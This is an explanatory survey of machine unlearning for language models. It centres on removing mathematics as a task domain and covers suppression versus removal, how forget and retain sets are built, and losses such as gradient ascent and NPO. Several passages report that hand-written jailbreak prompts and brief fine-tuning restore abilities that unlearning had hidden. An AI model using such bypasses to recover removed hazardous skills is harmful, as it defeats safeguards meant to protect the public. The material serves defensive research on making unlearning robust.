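# Removing a task domain such as mathematics from a language model, and checking that it is gone

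## What it means to remove a task domain

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses a chosen ability, or the influence of chosen data, but keeps its other abilities. The idea grew out of privacy law. The European "right to be forgotten" lets people demand the deletion of their data, which raised the question of how a company could remove someone's records from a model already trained on them. It is harder to remove a task domain, which is a whole class of tasks that rely on a shared skill. A language model without the mathematics domain should fail at word problems and algebra, including problems written after its training ended, but should still translate, summarise and answer questions about history. The difficulty is telling whether the model has lost the skill or has only stopped showing it.

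### How a language model computes

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the vectors by large tables of numbers and mixes in information from earlier tokens. The numbers in those tables are the model's weights, and there are often billions of them. The vector that a layer produces for a particular input is called a representation. The model uses the same weights to compute new representations for each input. After the last layer, it converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around the model then picks a token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. Given "7 times 12 is", a competent model puts most of the probability on "84".

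A language model's weights start as random numbers, and training adjusts them. Developers feed in text and measure the loss, which is the sum of −log p(next token | all earlier tokens) over the text and is large when the model gave the actual next tokens low probabilities. An optimiser then adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Pretraining repeats this over an enormous general corpus, and fine-tuning continues it briefly on a small, chosen set of examples. No engineer decides where in the weights mathematics should go, so no one can simply look up the place and delete it. Many unlearning methods instead fine-tune the model with a different loss. The simplest, gradient ascent, flips the sign of the loss so that each step makes the chosen text less likely, as *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes.

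### Data, facts and skills

*Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines the goal of unlearning as erasing the influence of a target and removing the capabilities that go with it. Either aim can be achieved without the other. Erasing the influence of data is mostly meant to protect copyright and privacy. The target is a list of documents, and success means that the model behaves as if it had trained only on the rest of its data.

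*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) gives an exact criterion for removing a fact, which is a different target from a task domain. Suppose the fact is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the true answer, θ the weights after training and U the unlearning procedure. U has removed the fact if the mutual information I(U(θ); Y) is zero. This means that if the organization had been founded in 1949, the weights after unlearning would have been the same, apart from the randomness of training. The criterion applies only to facts that nobody could practically guess from other knowledge.

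A skill has no such alternative history to compare against. Suppose a bakery packs 12 rolls in a box, fills 7 boxes and sells 3 of those boxes. It has (7 − 3) × 12 = 48 rolls left, and the result of that calculation could not have been 49. A model doesn't need to store this answer, because it can work it out.

Suppose that this very problem stood in the training data and the developer deletes it. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, use a score that Feldman introduced in 2020 to describe such cases:

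memorisation of x = Pr[correct on x after training with x] − Pr[correct on x after training without x]

A photograph of a cat with the label "chair" scores high because only a model that trained on it would give that label. The bakery problem scores close to zero because many other problems teach the same two steps, subtracting and then multiplying, and a model that trained on those gets 48 without training on this one. Triantafillou and colleagues conclude that perfectly undoing the training on examples that score this low means leaving the model as it is.

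Deleting more examples removes the skill only slowly. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) traces models' answers to influential documents in a sample of 2.5 billion pretraining tokens. A document that influenced a model's reasoning on one mathematical question tended to influence its reasoning on others of the same type. Factual questions showed no such pattern. The models also relied less on any single document when reasoning than when recalling facts, probably because they learn procedures from many texts that describe or apply them. A developer who wanted to remove the skill would have to find those texts, perhaps including a recipe that doubles its quantities.

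Qiu and colleagues classify capabilities as abstract "entities" and observe that researchers usually turn a request to forget an entity into a set of samples related to it. For mathematics, the forget set (the examples that stand for what the model should lose) is only a sample of the domain, so unlearning has to generalise from it, much as learning did.

### The dispute over the word

Two papers from 2026 object to using "unlearning" for all these different jobs, but they would reserve the word for opposite ones. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that language-model research overuses "machine unlearning" and should keep the term for a single guarantee. A procedure unlearns a precisely listed forget set F if the models it produces are indistinguishable, within a stated tolerance under a stated distance, from models retrained from scratch on the training data without F. They exclude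 methods that lower the probability of certain answers, scramble the representations of certain inputs, overwrite a fact, train the model to refuse, or filter its output from outside, because none of these aims at that guarantee. On their account, WMDP, a benchmark of questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cyber security, measures capability suppression, and so would a benchmark of lost mathematics.

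Yoon and colleagues base their argument on what they call derived capabilities, which are abilities that plausibly come from training on F and extend beyond the examples in F. In one of their cases, a developer trains a model, without permission, on step-by-step mathematics solutions that another company's model generated. The developer's model gets better at mathematics, and later the developer has to unlearn the solutions. If the test consists of the same questions, a model can pass by refusing to answer them while keeping its gain on every other problem. Yoon and colleagues would instead test on new problems and compare the result with a model that never trained on the solutions or, if no such model exists, with the best checkpoint from before the solutions were introduced. The unlearned model must lose the gain if the reference model lacks it, however useful the gain is, but it should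 still solve any problem that the reference model can solve thanks to other data.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, use the competing definition, which they call capabilities-focused. The forget set contains curated examples of what the model should lose, and the retain set contains curated examples of what it should keep. Neither set has to come from the training data. They judge success by how well the model performs on the desired tasks, and how well it performs on the undesired ones after elicitation, meaning a serious effort to draw out any remaining ability.

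A model can meet one of these definitions and fail another. If a large model trained on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, is retrained without it, the model will most likely still solve word problems. This counts as perfect unlearning of GSM8K under the retraining standard, but as no unlearning under the capability standard.

Experiments on task domains need the capability definition, if only because their forget sets often weren't part of the training data. *Reveal and Release* (2025) tries to remove coding ability while keeping mathematics. Its forget set consists of programs that the model itself wrote in response to prompts from MBPP, a set of short Python problems, so there is no training corpus to remove them from.

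Triantafillou and colleagues propose a reference model for removing a skill. They call deleting listed examples "untraining" and use "unlearning" for removing a whole behaviour. If S is the forget set and S-full is the complete set of training examples that show the behaviour, unlearning from S should yield a model indistinguishable from one trained without any of S-full. They concede that some general abilities, such as edge detection, may have no natural S-full. Mathematics is an awkward case because a filter can catch textbooks and competition problems, but counting and comparing appear in almost any text with prices or dates.

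Yoon and colleagues say they could accept "unlearning" as an umbrella term if each use is qualified with an explicit guarantee and baseline, so the disagreement about the name is smaller than it looks. Their demand for a reference model matters more. It also applies to work on capabilities, because a low score alone doesn't show whether a skill is lost or hidden.

### Four claims that the domain is gone

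A statement that mathematics is gone from a model can mean any of four things. From weakest to strongest:

1. The model fails the usual test.
2. The model fails under any prompt.
3. The model's representations no longer carry what the task needs.
4. The model relearns the task no faster than a never-trained model, that is, a comparison model trained in the same way but without the domain's data.

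It is easy to show that a model fails the usual test, but this reveals little about why it fails. *Reveal and Release* reports that its method cut the share of problems solved on MBPP+, a version of MBPP with many more test cases, from 56.6 per cent to zero, and calls this "near-complete removal of coding ability". A model would also score zero if it refused to answer, or if it wrote sound code in a form that the scoring program could not run. Jiang, Chan and colleagues (2025) report a failure of this kind in *Graceful Forgetting in Generative Language Models*. After their model had learned GSM8K, where answers are free-form numbers, while forgetting a multiple-choice task, it did badly on other multiple-choice tasks as well. Its reasoning still looked coherent, but it often failed to pick one of the options at the end.

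Tests can refute the claim that a model fails under every prompt, but they can't confirm it, because there are endlessly many prompts to try. Someone could always rephrase the bakery problem, write it in Korean or hide it inside another request. Deeb and Roger give the example of RMU, an unlearning method that disturbs representations in chosen layers. It held up well against many automated attacks, but hand-written prompts later got past it.

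Examining a model's representations avoids the need to find a prompt that elicits the removed knowledge. *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) used activation patching, which overwrites a model's internal values with values from another run. Patching largely restored the output about the supposedly forgotten knowledge, which suggests that fine-tuning had changed how the model retrieves the knowledge but left much of it in place. These experiments tested knowledge rather than a skill like arithmetic. Failing to find knowledge in the representations is also weaker evidence than finding it. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers that try to detect given information in the representations, do poorly on RMU models, yet Deeb and Roger note that jailbreaks still work on these models. A model never trained on mathematics will presumably still represent the size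 of numbers if it has read prices and dates, so a fair test is whether the unlearned model's representations contain more mathematical information than that model's do.

The relearning claim is about how much training it takes to restore the ability. Brief fine-tuning often reverses unlearning, and Lee and colleagues found this even in a model they had tuned until its outputs nearly matched those of a model never trained on the domain. Deeb and Roger object that relearning time lacks a reliable baseline, so if accuracy returns after some number of steps, nobody can tell whether the method had hidden the information or removed it. A model never trained on the domain provides that baseline, but one almost never exists for a large commercial model.

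Suppression and removal are best defined by how much effort it takes to restore the skill. A skill is suppressed if the model no longer shows it but someone can bring it back with little effort, and removed if bringing it back takes about as much effort as teaching it to a model that never had it. Every method of restoring the skill counts, including prompting, because some removal methods aim specifically to slow down fine-tuning. A model treated this way might relearn the skill as slowly as a model that never had it, yet still solve the bakery problem when the prompt is worded the right way. Its skill is then only suppressed. Many results will fall between suppression and removal.

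### Why anyone would remove a domain

How much of this a developer needs depends on the purpose. The most common purpose is to keep a model to its job. A bank's customer-service assistant, for example, has no need to do algebra homework. Suppression is usually enough for this purpose, since the bank's customers cannot access the weights and have little reason to try. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, add efficiency as a motive. They count arithmetic among the areas where specialised modules tend to beat language models on correctness and computational efficiency, and ask whether models might do better to drop redundant abilities and call a tool instead. Only the correctness argument weakens as models improve.

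Graceful forgetting requires even less. It aims to help a model learn another task, on the theory that some of what the model learned in pretraining gets in the way. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3.2-1B, a small open model, on one of five question-answering sets while unlearning another. They had the model answer questions from the task to be forgotten, ranked the answers by how strongly each seemed to conflict with the new task, and mixed in one high-ranking answer, with its loss reversed, for every seven learning examples. Compared with plain fine-tuning, unlearning GSM8K in this way raised accuracy on psychology questions from 46.4 to about 49.4 per cent, a relative gain of 6.33 per cent. Gains on science, sentiment and dentistry questions were between 1.5 and 4 per cent. Other pairings lowered accuracy, including on dentistry questions when the model unlearned science or psychology.

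The schedule mattered a great deal. When GSM8K was unlearned before the model was trained on the new task, accuracy on the science questions ended at roughly 15 per cent, compared with 43 per cent under plain fine-tuning, a relative drop of 65.6 per cent. Jiang and colleagues attribute such collapses to damage to basic knowledge from pretraining, so unlearning the mathematics examples evidently removed much else as well. The interleaved schedule did not reliably erase the task it was meant to sacrifice either. In the psychology run GSM8K accuracy fell by 61.2 per cent, and across all pairs only about half came close to a complete loss. This is acceptable for a method meant to improve fine-tuning, but it is weak evidence that mathematics can be removed.

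A stricter use is ablation, which means taking a part out to see what still works. Yang (2025), in *Unlearning as Ablation*, proposes it as a test of whether models can discover things or only recall them. The experimenter picks a theorem of moderate difficulty and makes the model unlearn it together with its "forget-closure", which covers its proofs and paraphrases, the lemmas that lead to it, and the longer chains of reasoning from which it follows. The model then tries to prove the theorem again from the axioms, and a proof assistant such as Lean checks the result. Yang suggests a parallel trial with a known string-matching algorithm and a hidden test suite, but reports no experiments. The test requires removal, because a model that has only suppressed the theorem could recall it and appear to discover it. The experimenter also has to decide where the forget-closure ends, because the axioms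 entail the theorem too but have to stay. A failed proof would be ambiguous, because unlearning might have damaged the model's ability to prove anything, and the suggested check on unrelated general-knowledge questions could miss that damage.

Safety research has the most demanding reason for removing a domain. Developers would like to remove the skills behind cyberweapons and bioweapons, but an attacker who holds the weights can fine-tune the model, so removal gives real protection only if relearning is slow. Mathematics and arithmetic serve as harmless stand-ins for these skills. Lee and colleagues trained small models on arithmetic, then tried to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. This work involves no dangerous material, the answers are easy to check, and the models are small enough that researchers can also train one that was never taught the removed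 operations. The stand-in is imperfect because dangerous ability mixes skill with particular facts, and multiplication involves very few facts. Deeb and Roger had to filter WMDP before using it for their test of facts, partly because some of its questions call for skill. A method that removes multiplication may therefore still leave facts such as a toxin recipe in the model.

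## Deciding what belongs to the domain and what must stay

Mathematics has no agreed border. Most people would count algebra as mathematics and few would count reading a price list, but a model may use some of the same skills for both. Before choosing a method, a developer therefore has to list which tasks the model should lose, which it should keep and which it may either lose or keep. The developer then uses this list to build the forget set, the retain set and the final grid of tests.

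### A specification for a bank's assistant

Suppose a bank wants its customer-service assistant to stop solving mathematics problems. The assistant explains accounts, cards and fees, and it hands any calculation to a separate calculator program. Its specification might look like this:

| Area | Must go | Must stay | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 47 × 86 | Counting the items in a short list | 2 + 3 |
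| Word problems | The bakery's remaining rolls | Following a story that has numbers in it | Turning "three months at £4" into 3 × 4 for the calculator |
| Algebra | Solving 3x + 5 = 20 | – | Explaining a formula in the bank's terms |
| Proof | Showing that two odd numbers have an even sum | Giving reasons why a payment failed | Logic puzzles without numbers |
| Multiple-choice mathematics | Picking 15 per cent of 80 from five options | Picking an option on any other subject | – |
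| Code | – | – | Writing a short Python function |
| Physics | Distance covered in 3 hours at 60 km/h | Why metal feels colder than wood | – |
| Dates | – | Which of two payments is due first | Counting the days between them |
| Prices | The cost of 37 transfers at £1.35 | Whether a £4 fee is lower than a £6 fee | Adding two fees |
| Tables | Averaging a column | Finding the fee for a foreign withdrawal | Finding the largest number in a column |

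Most areas have entries in more than one column, so a subject's name isn't enough to decide what goes into the forget set. For example, the physics question about distance is a word problem with units, while the one about metal needs no calculation. Multiple-choice mathematics has to be removed without damaging the model's ability to handle the multiple-choice format, a problem Jiang and colleagues ran into.

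Some tasks are uncertain, either because the bank doesn't yet know whether it needs them or because nobody knows whether a model can lose one skill without the other. The hardest entry is turning "three months at £4" into 3 × 4. The assistant has to do this to use the calculator, but it is also most of the work in a word problem. If the bank keeps it, a customer can still get the assistant to solve the bakery problem with the calculator. The bank could avoid this by making the calculator accept only fixed kinds of input, such as a fee and a number of months.

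Where code belongs is uncertain for a different reason. The bank doesn't need it or want to remove it, but *Reveal and Release* cites earlier evidence that coding and mathematics activate overlapping neurons. It is sensible to leave such tasks out of both sets and measure performance on them before and after unlearning.

Under the retraining standard of Yoon and colleagues, the bank would have to remove price comparison if the assistant had learned it only from the forget data. The bank cares about what its assistant can do, so it can instead use the capability definition and keep price comparison, regardless of where the assistant learned it.

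A developer can also divide mathematics by existing labels. *Mechanism-Guided Selective Unlearning for RLVR-Induced Reasoning* (2026), for example, uses the categories in MATH, a dataset of competition problems. It puts counting and probability, geometry, and number theory in the forget set and the others in the retain set. Using existing labels saves work, but these labels sort problems by topic, so a geometry problem in the forget set may need the same algebra as a problem in the retain set.

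### Where the forget set comes from

The quickest source of examples is the training split of a benchmark. GSM8K has thousands of word problems with worked solutions, but they all have much the same form, a short story in English with a single number as the answer. A model might learn to fail on that form and still solve the same problem when it is written as an equation.

In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured a gap of this kind for facts. They used an older set of questions to make a small Llama model unlearn facts about the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster. One method, NPO, lowers the probability of unwanted answers relative to the original model. It cut the model's accuracy on direct questions about these facts from 92 to 16 per cent. When they reversed the questions, stating each fact and asking for the event, accuracy was still 92 per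 cent. With new training data that included reversed questions, this figure fell to zero, but a model unlearned with another method, RMU, still scored 96 per cent.

A forget set for the bank should therefore contain the bakery problem in several forms: as a story, as the expression (7 − 3) × 12, as a multiple-choice question, and in reverse, with 48 rolls remaining and the number of boxes sold as the unknown.

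Another option is to generate the forget set with the model itself. *Reveal and Release* argues for this because outside data may miss part of what a model knows and may include things it never learned. The method searches for instructions that make the model produce varied text relevant to the target. For coding, programs counted as relevant if they passed their tests. Three rounds of search, starting from MBPP's prompts without the solutions, produced 1,009 different programs from Llama3-8B-Instruct, compared with the 374 reference solutions in MBPP itself. The retain set was GSM8K's training split.

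The experimenters trained a small add-on module of weights on these programs and subtracted it from the model. MBPP fell from 65.9 to 5.3 per cent, but GSM8K also fell, from 74.4 to 59.6 per cent. Adding a module trained on GSM8K raised GSM8K to 68.2 per cent and MBPP to 10.6 per cent, although the module's training data contained word problems and no programming tasks. A second, weaker subtraction brought MBPP down to 0.3 per cent and left GSM8K at 65.1 per cent. The paper describes mathematics as preserved, although this score is about nine points below the original. In the same comparison, RMU kept all of the GSM8K score but left MBPP at 20.6 per cent.

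It is hard to tell how much the self-generated programs contributed, because a module trained on outside data and subtracted only once gave nearly the same result, 1.9 per cent on MBPP and 65.2 on GSM8K. The paper directly compares the two kinds of data, at equal levels of forgetting, only for toxic language and the recognition of names in text. The model's own text did less damage in both.

Self-generated data also covers only what the prompts elicit. One of the best instructions the search found is to write a function that takes an integer and returns a string. MBPP's problems are short, so neither the forget set nor the test covers debugging a long program or writing a database query. The retain set can also distort the retention result. When the experimenters repeated the procedure on Mistral-7B, another open model, its GSM8K score rose from 37.6 to 44.1 per cent. The retain set had evidently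 taught the model some mathematics, so a good score afterwards doesn't prove that unlearning spared the skill it had before. To remove mathematics this way, a developer would put the model's own solutions to word problems in the forget set and programs in the retain set, and would need more than one benchmark for each domain.

Synthetic textbooks cover more of a domain and can be generated from its name alone. In *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini divide a domain into ten subdomains and list 20 points for each subdomain at each of four levels, from elementary school to PhD. The model then wrote five chapters on each of the 800 points. Zhu and colleagues split the 4,000 chapters into sentences and kept the 20,000 longest.

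Zhu and colleagues tested textbook forget sets on biosecurity, cyber security and the Harry Potter novels. The textbooks often worked nearly as well as forget sets compiled by experts. One exception was RMU on Llama3-8B, where the experts' set cut accuracy on hazardous biology from 71.0 to 27.8 per cent, but the textbook set cut it only to 49.2. A simpler set, for which GPT-4o-mini listed key facts about biosecurity, had no effect. Variety may explain part of the difference. When Zhu and colleagues removed the intermediate steps, the text became more repetitive, and the balance of forgetting and retention got worse for biosecurity and Harry Potter, though not for cyber security.

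Mathematics was not among their domains, and the last step of the procedure, which keeps only the longest sentences, would work badly for it. In a mathematics textbook, those sentences are mostly explanations, so the step would discard lines such as 7 × 12 = 84 and break up the worked solutions. The model might then lose the ability to discuss multiplication but still be able to multiply.

A developer with access to a training corpus can search it for the domain instead. Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, tested this on a target that should be easier to find than a skill, the exact words of songs and books. They compared four curators, meaning procedures that turn a request into a forget set. Two used BM25, a standard search method that ranks documents by shared words, on different corpora. Another looked for exact matches, and the last simply took the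 passages that the test would use. Each request named 50 works. A passage counted as extractable if the model, given 100 characters, assigned a probability of at least 0.001 to the next 100. With the same unlearning method throughout, the averages over six models were:

| Curator | Fall in extractable passages, requested works (%) | Fall in extractable passages, other works (%) | Change in GSM8K (points) |
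|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, pretraining corpus | 21.4 | 23.4 | −0.9 |
| BM25, later training corpus | 20.5 | 26.1 | −1.0 |
| Exact matches | 21.6 | 26.2 | +1.0 |
| The test passages themselves | 99.4 | 86.3 | −4.7 |

The searches suppressed the works the model was meant to keep at least as much as those it was meant to forget. Using the test passages made the model forget the target works more thoroughly, but the other works disappeared almost as completely. These results are averages, and individual models differed widely. The first BM25 curator cut extractable passages by 43.1 per cent in the 32-billion-parameter OLMo-3 but by only 1.0 per cent in the 7-billion one. With the test passages, the GSM8K score fell by 23.1 points in Nemotron-9B and rose by about three in three other models, although the request had nothing to do with mathematics.

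The unlearning method mattered just as much. On three of the models, identical forget sets from the first curator gave 10.5 per cent suppression with one method, 32.8 per cent with RMU and 98.2 per cent with UNDIAL. UNDIAL also suppressed 83.5 per cent of the extractable passages from other works, and no combination was selective. The curators' forget sets differed in size, and larger sets meant more training steps, so comparing the curators doesn't isolate the effect of the text they chose.

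Selectivity is poor partly because the words of a well-known song are scattered across many documents. Jha and colleagues found text from "Never Gonna Give You Up" in at least 147 documents of one corpus, and their examples from the web include a file of Python code and a restaurant review. Mathematics must be even more scattered, and it has no fixed wording to search for.

### Why the retain set needs near neighbours

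Many experiments use general text as the retain set, often WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. This can fail to protect mathematics when the developer is removing a different domain. Zhu and colleagues used WikiText when they tested CTFTime, a forget set for cyber security that other researchers had scraped from the web. After RMU with this set, Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 50.2 to 4.5 per cent, while its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, stayed at about 60. With the synthetic textbook on cyber security as the forget set instead, GSM8K accuracy stayed at 48.7 per cent. The choice of forget set therefore caused much of the damage, but WikiText did little to prevent it, and a developer who checked only MMLU would have missed it.

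More general text is unlikely to fix this. *RA²* (2026), which deals with abilities close to the forget set, compares retain sets of 25 to 500 different WikiText examples, repeating the smaller sets to keep the total number of training examples the same. MMLU was 56.0 per cent with 25 different examples and 56.6 per cent with 500. Scores on neighbouring abilities went up and down without a clear pattern.

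Unlearning does the most damage to knowledge close to what is being removed. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) measures how far each retain example lies from the forget set in the model's representations and how much the model's answer changes after unlearning. Answers to the closest examples changed most, so the method samples those examples more often during training. Peleg and colleagues found a similar pattern when they graded questions by how close they were in meaning to the target. Before unlearning, their model answered 44 per cent of questions about the shuttle Challenger that had nothing to do with the disaster. After training on the older question set, four of the six unlearning methods reduced this to zero, and the other two to 12 and 16 per cent. General knowledge remained at 84 per cent or more under five of the six methods.

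Neighbours can resemble the domain in form or wording as well as in meaning. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (Bushipaka et al., 2025) describes neighbours that share only the form of a question, such as "When was X born?" asked about two unrelated people. For mathematics, these would be questions like "How many players are in a football team?", which ask for a number but need no calculation. Unlearning can also harm answers to questions that merely share a word with the removed material. After unlearning with the older question set, most of the models Peleg and colleagues tested could no longer name the first letter that repeats in the word "Challenger". A bank's assistant with mathematics removed must still handle non-mathematical questions that contain "interest", "balance" or "product".

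Better retain data can make an old method work. Peleg and colleagues wrote training questions at graded distances from the disaster and added others that shared only its wording or form. One of the methods they tested combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. With the older data, this method cut accuracy on everything that should stay from 51.1 to 23.8 per cent. With the new data, accuracy was 45.2 per cent, and the model also revealed fewer of the facts it was meant to forget. The forget questions had also improved, so the retain set does not explain the whole gain. NPO's retention did not improve with the new data.

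For the bank, the most useful retain examples are close relatives of the forget examples that need no calculation. "A transfer costs £4 and a withdrawal £6. Which is cheaper?" belongs in the retain set, and the same two fees with the question "What do three of each cost?" belongs in the forget set. The developer has to check every pair, because a retain example that needs multiplication will teach the model to multiply again. Some kinds of neighbour should appear only in the tests, because otherwise a good result may show only that the model has practised those questions.

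### Naming only what stays

Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *Exclusive Unlearning*, do away with the list of things to forget. The developer supplies a retain set, and the model unlearns whatever else it tends to write. The loss that training minimises is

L = λ · E[log p(x)] + (1 − λ) · E[−log p(y)]

where x is text that the model generates itself, y is an example from the retain set, and λ sets the balance between them. The second term is ordinary fine-tuning. The first makes the model's own text less likely and pushes its predictions towards a uniform distribution, in which every token is equally probable and the output is gibberish. The model invents the user's messages as well as the replies, and those messages need to be varied. When Sasaki and colleagues shortened them from 64 tokens to 16 in a medical experiment, jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request, went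 from almost never working to working in 33 to 40 per cent of cases.

In one set of experiments mathematics was the skill to keep, and the retain set was MetaMathQA, a collection of mathematics questions with worked answers. Accuracy before and after, in per cent, was:

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | MathQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13.1 → 42.7 | 14.9 → 15.1 | 22.7 → 22.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 18.5 → 60.4 | 23.0 → 28.7 | 24.7 → 24.8 |
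| OLMo-2-1B | 42.7 → 51.1 | 8.7 → 11.2 | 23.5 → 24.0 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 71.3 → 71.5 | 6.9 → 14.4 | 24.7 → 24.2 |

Forgetting everything else did not make the models better at mathematics. Fine-tuning on MetaMathQA alone raised the smallest model's GSM8K score to 41.2 per cent, so nearly all of that model's gain came from the retain set. Compared with fine-tuning alone, Exclusive Unlearning lowered the 3-billion-parameter Llama's GSM8K score by about six points and changed the other models' scores by less than two. The MathQA results are little help either way, because the questions have five options and all the scores are close to guessing. After Exclusive Unlearning, jailbreaks succeeded in at most 0.3 per cent of cases, compared with about 50 per cent for the original 1-billion-parameter Llama. In these tests, the software replaced near-uniform output with a fixed refusal.

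The method can also remove mathematics if the retain set covers a different domain. When Sasaki and colleagues retained only medicine, the largest model's GSM8K score fell from 71.3 to 0.4 per cent, and the other models' scores fell to about one per cent or less. The largest model's MMLU score also fell, from 44.2 to 23.1 per cent, which is slightly below chance, so the removal was far from selective.

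The requests that survived didn't exactly match the retain set either. Requests near medicine in the model's representations often survived, including a question about music for falling asleep, and so did a request for an apology to a customer about a late order. If the bank's retain set is full of questions about fees and interest rates, word problems about percentages may survive too, because they are close to it, even though the bank wants them removed. The bank also has to list every benign thing its customers might ask, because the method is likely to remove whatever lies far from the retain set.

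The model also does not lose its other abilities permanently. After Sasaki and colleagues fine-tuned one of their models on 400 general instructions, attacks succeeded about 40 per cent of the time, and they conclude that the harmful abilities were suppressed but not fully erased. They ran this test with harmful requests, so it does not show how quickly GSM8K accuracy would return in the medical models. They recommend the method for narrow applications in which nobody fine-tunes the model afterwards. A bank can meet this condition if it keeps the weights to itself.

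## Fine-tuning a model to forget a task

With a forget set and a retain set in hand, a developer can fine-tune the model on both at once. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, compare twelve methods of this kind and write their common form as

L = L_forget + λ · L_retain

The first term is small when the model does badly on the forget set, and the second is small when it still does well on the retain set. The number λ sets the weight of the second term. The methods differ mostly in the first term.

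A single answer shows how they differ. Suppose that after the prompt "7 times 12 is", the original model gives the token "84" a probability of 0.90, "eighty" 0.05, "82" 0.03 and all other tokens 0.02 in total. In the formulas below, x is a question and y is its correct answer. The model in training gives y the probability p(y|x), and the original model gave it p₀(y|x). When the answer is a whole worked solution, p(y|x) is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. E is an average over the forget set or the retain set.

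### Making the right answer less likely

Gradient ascent minimises

L_forget = E[log p(y|x)]

which pushes the 0.90 for "84" towards zero. The trouble is that this loss has no lowest value. It is −4.6 when the probability is 0.01 and −9.2 when it is 0.0001, so there is always something to gain from going further. The push also gets stronger as the answer disappears. Before a model outputs probabilities, it computes a score for each token, and the gradient on the score of "84" is 1 − p. That is 0.1 at the start but 0.999 once the probability has fallen to 0.001, so training pushes hardest on the answers that the model has already lost.

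Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, blame this for what they call catastrophic collapse. They used TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors, and measured how closely Llama-2-7B-chat, after unlearning, matched a model that had never trained on the authors to be forgotten. When the target was 1 per cent of the authors, gradient ascent produced the closest match after six steps. The match then got drastically worse, until the model produced gibberish. Stopping early would help, but they found no pattern for deciding when to stop.

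Each training step that lowers the probability of "84" also raises the score of every other token in proportion to that token's probability. If "eighty" is already more likely than "82", it gains more and its lead grows. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) describes this problem, in which the probability may move to a near-synonym. The model then answers "eighty-four", and a scoring program that looks for digits counts the skill as gone even though the model can still do the arithmetic.

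Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set:

L = E_forget[log p(y|x)] − λ · E_retain[log p(y|x)]

Its first term does the same thing to "84" as gradient ascent, while its second term repairs damage elsewhere. But the first term still has no lower bound, and in the test with 1 per cent of the authors, this version also peaked at the sixth step and then collapsed. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) give an example of the damage in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*. When asked where the Eiffel Tower is, their model correctly answered Paris and then repeated the word "work" over and over.

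Some methods use a different retain term, λ · E_retain[KL(p‖p₀)]. The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are the same, so this term keeps the model's predictions on the retain set close to its earlier ones. Ordinary training on the retain set, by contrast, can also teach the model something new, as the GSM8K retain set evidently did for Mistral-7B in *Reveal and Release*.

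Negative preference optimization, or NPO, puts a floor under the forget loss:

L_forget = (2/β) · E[log(1 + (p(y|x) / p₀(y|x))^β)]

This can't fall below zero. Its gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight,

W = 2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β)

which starts at 1 and shrinks as the answer becomes less likely than it was in the original model. The constant β sets how quickly the brake takes hold, and as β approaches zero NPO turns back into gradient ascent. For a simple classifier, Zhang, Lin and colleagues prove that the weights move away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to its logarithm under NPO.

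W falls much faster for long answers than for short ones. With β = 0.1, the top of the range that Fan and colleagues searched, W is still 0.77 after the probability of "84" falls from 0.90 to 0.009. At the same β, halving the probability of every token in a 100-token worked solution makes the solution 2¹⁰⁰ times less likely, and W drops to about 0.002. Training on that solution then almost stops, although the correct token may still be the most probable one at many steps. SimNPO, a later variant, avoids this by using the average log probability per token, and it doesn't need the original model.

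On TOFU, NPO with a retain term was the only method that still came acceptably close to the retrained model when the model had to forget 10 per cent of the authors. Raising the weight of the retain term from 0 to 2 improved both this match and general performance, but raising it to 5 made the match worse. Zhang, Lin and colleagues suspect that the retain data preserve the form of an answer while NPO changes its content. If the same happened with mathematics, the model would write fluent solutions with wrong answers.

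NPO can still damage knowledge and abilities that the model should keep. Yuan and colleagues examined an NPO model that was meant to retain facts about a certain author, but its output gave the number of novels the author had published as five instead of nine and then listed invented titles. Fan and colleagues used NPO to remove hazardous biology from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Accuracy on WMDP fell to 28 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing, but NPO did this by lowering the scores of all four option letters together, and the model could produce strings of junk when it had to write out an answer. It scored 46 per cent on MMLU, compared with 60 per cent for a model that RMU had brought to nearly the same WMDP accuracy.

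### Making the answers equally likely

Maximum-entropy unlearning gives the model a definite target, which is to have no preference at all. Entropy, H = −Σ p log p, measures how evenly a distribution is spread, and for a vocabulary of V tokens its highest possible value is log V. The loss is the shortfall,

L_forget = E[log V − H]

averaged over the token positions in the forget set. In a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, "84" would end up with a probability of about 0.000008, and so would "eighty", "82" and "giraffe". *Exclusive Unlearning* aims at the same flat distribution for the text that a model generates itself.

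Yuan and colleagues prefer this target because nobody can predict how a retrained model would respond. As a stand-in for one, they examined a model trained only on the other TOFU authors. It made up plausible answers to the forget questions, and GPT-4o judged 74 per cent of its outputs to be hallucinations. A method that imitated this model perfectly would produce false statements about what the developer wanted to remove.

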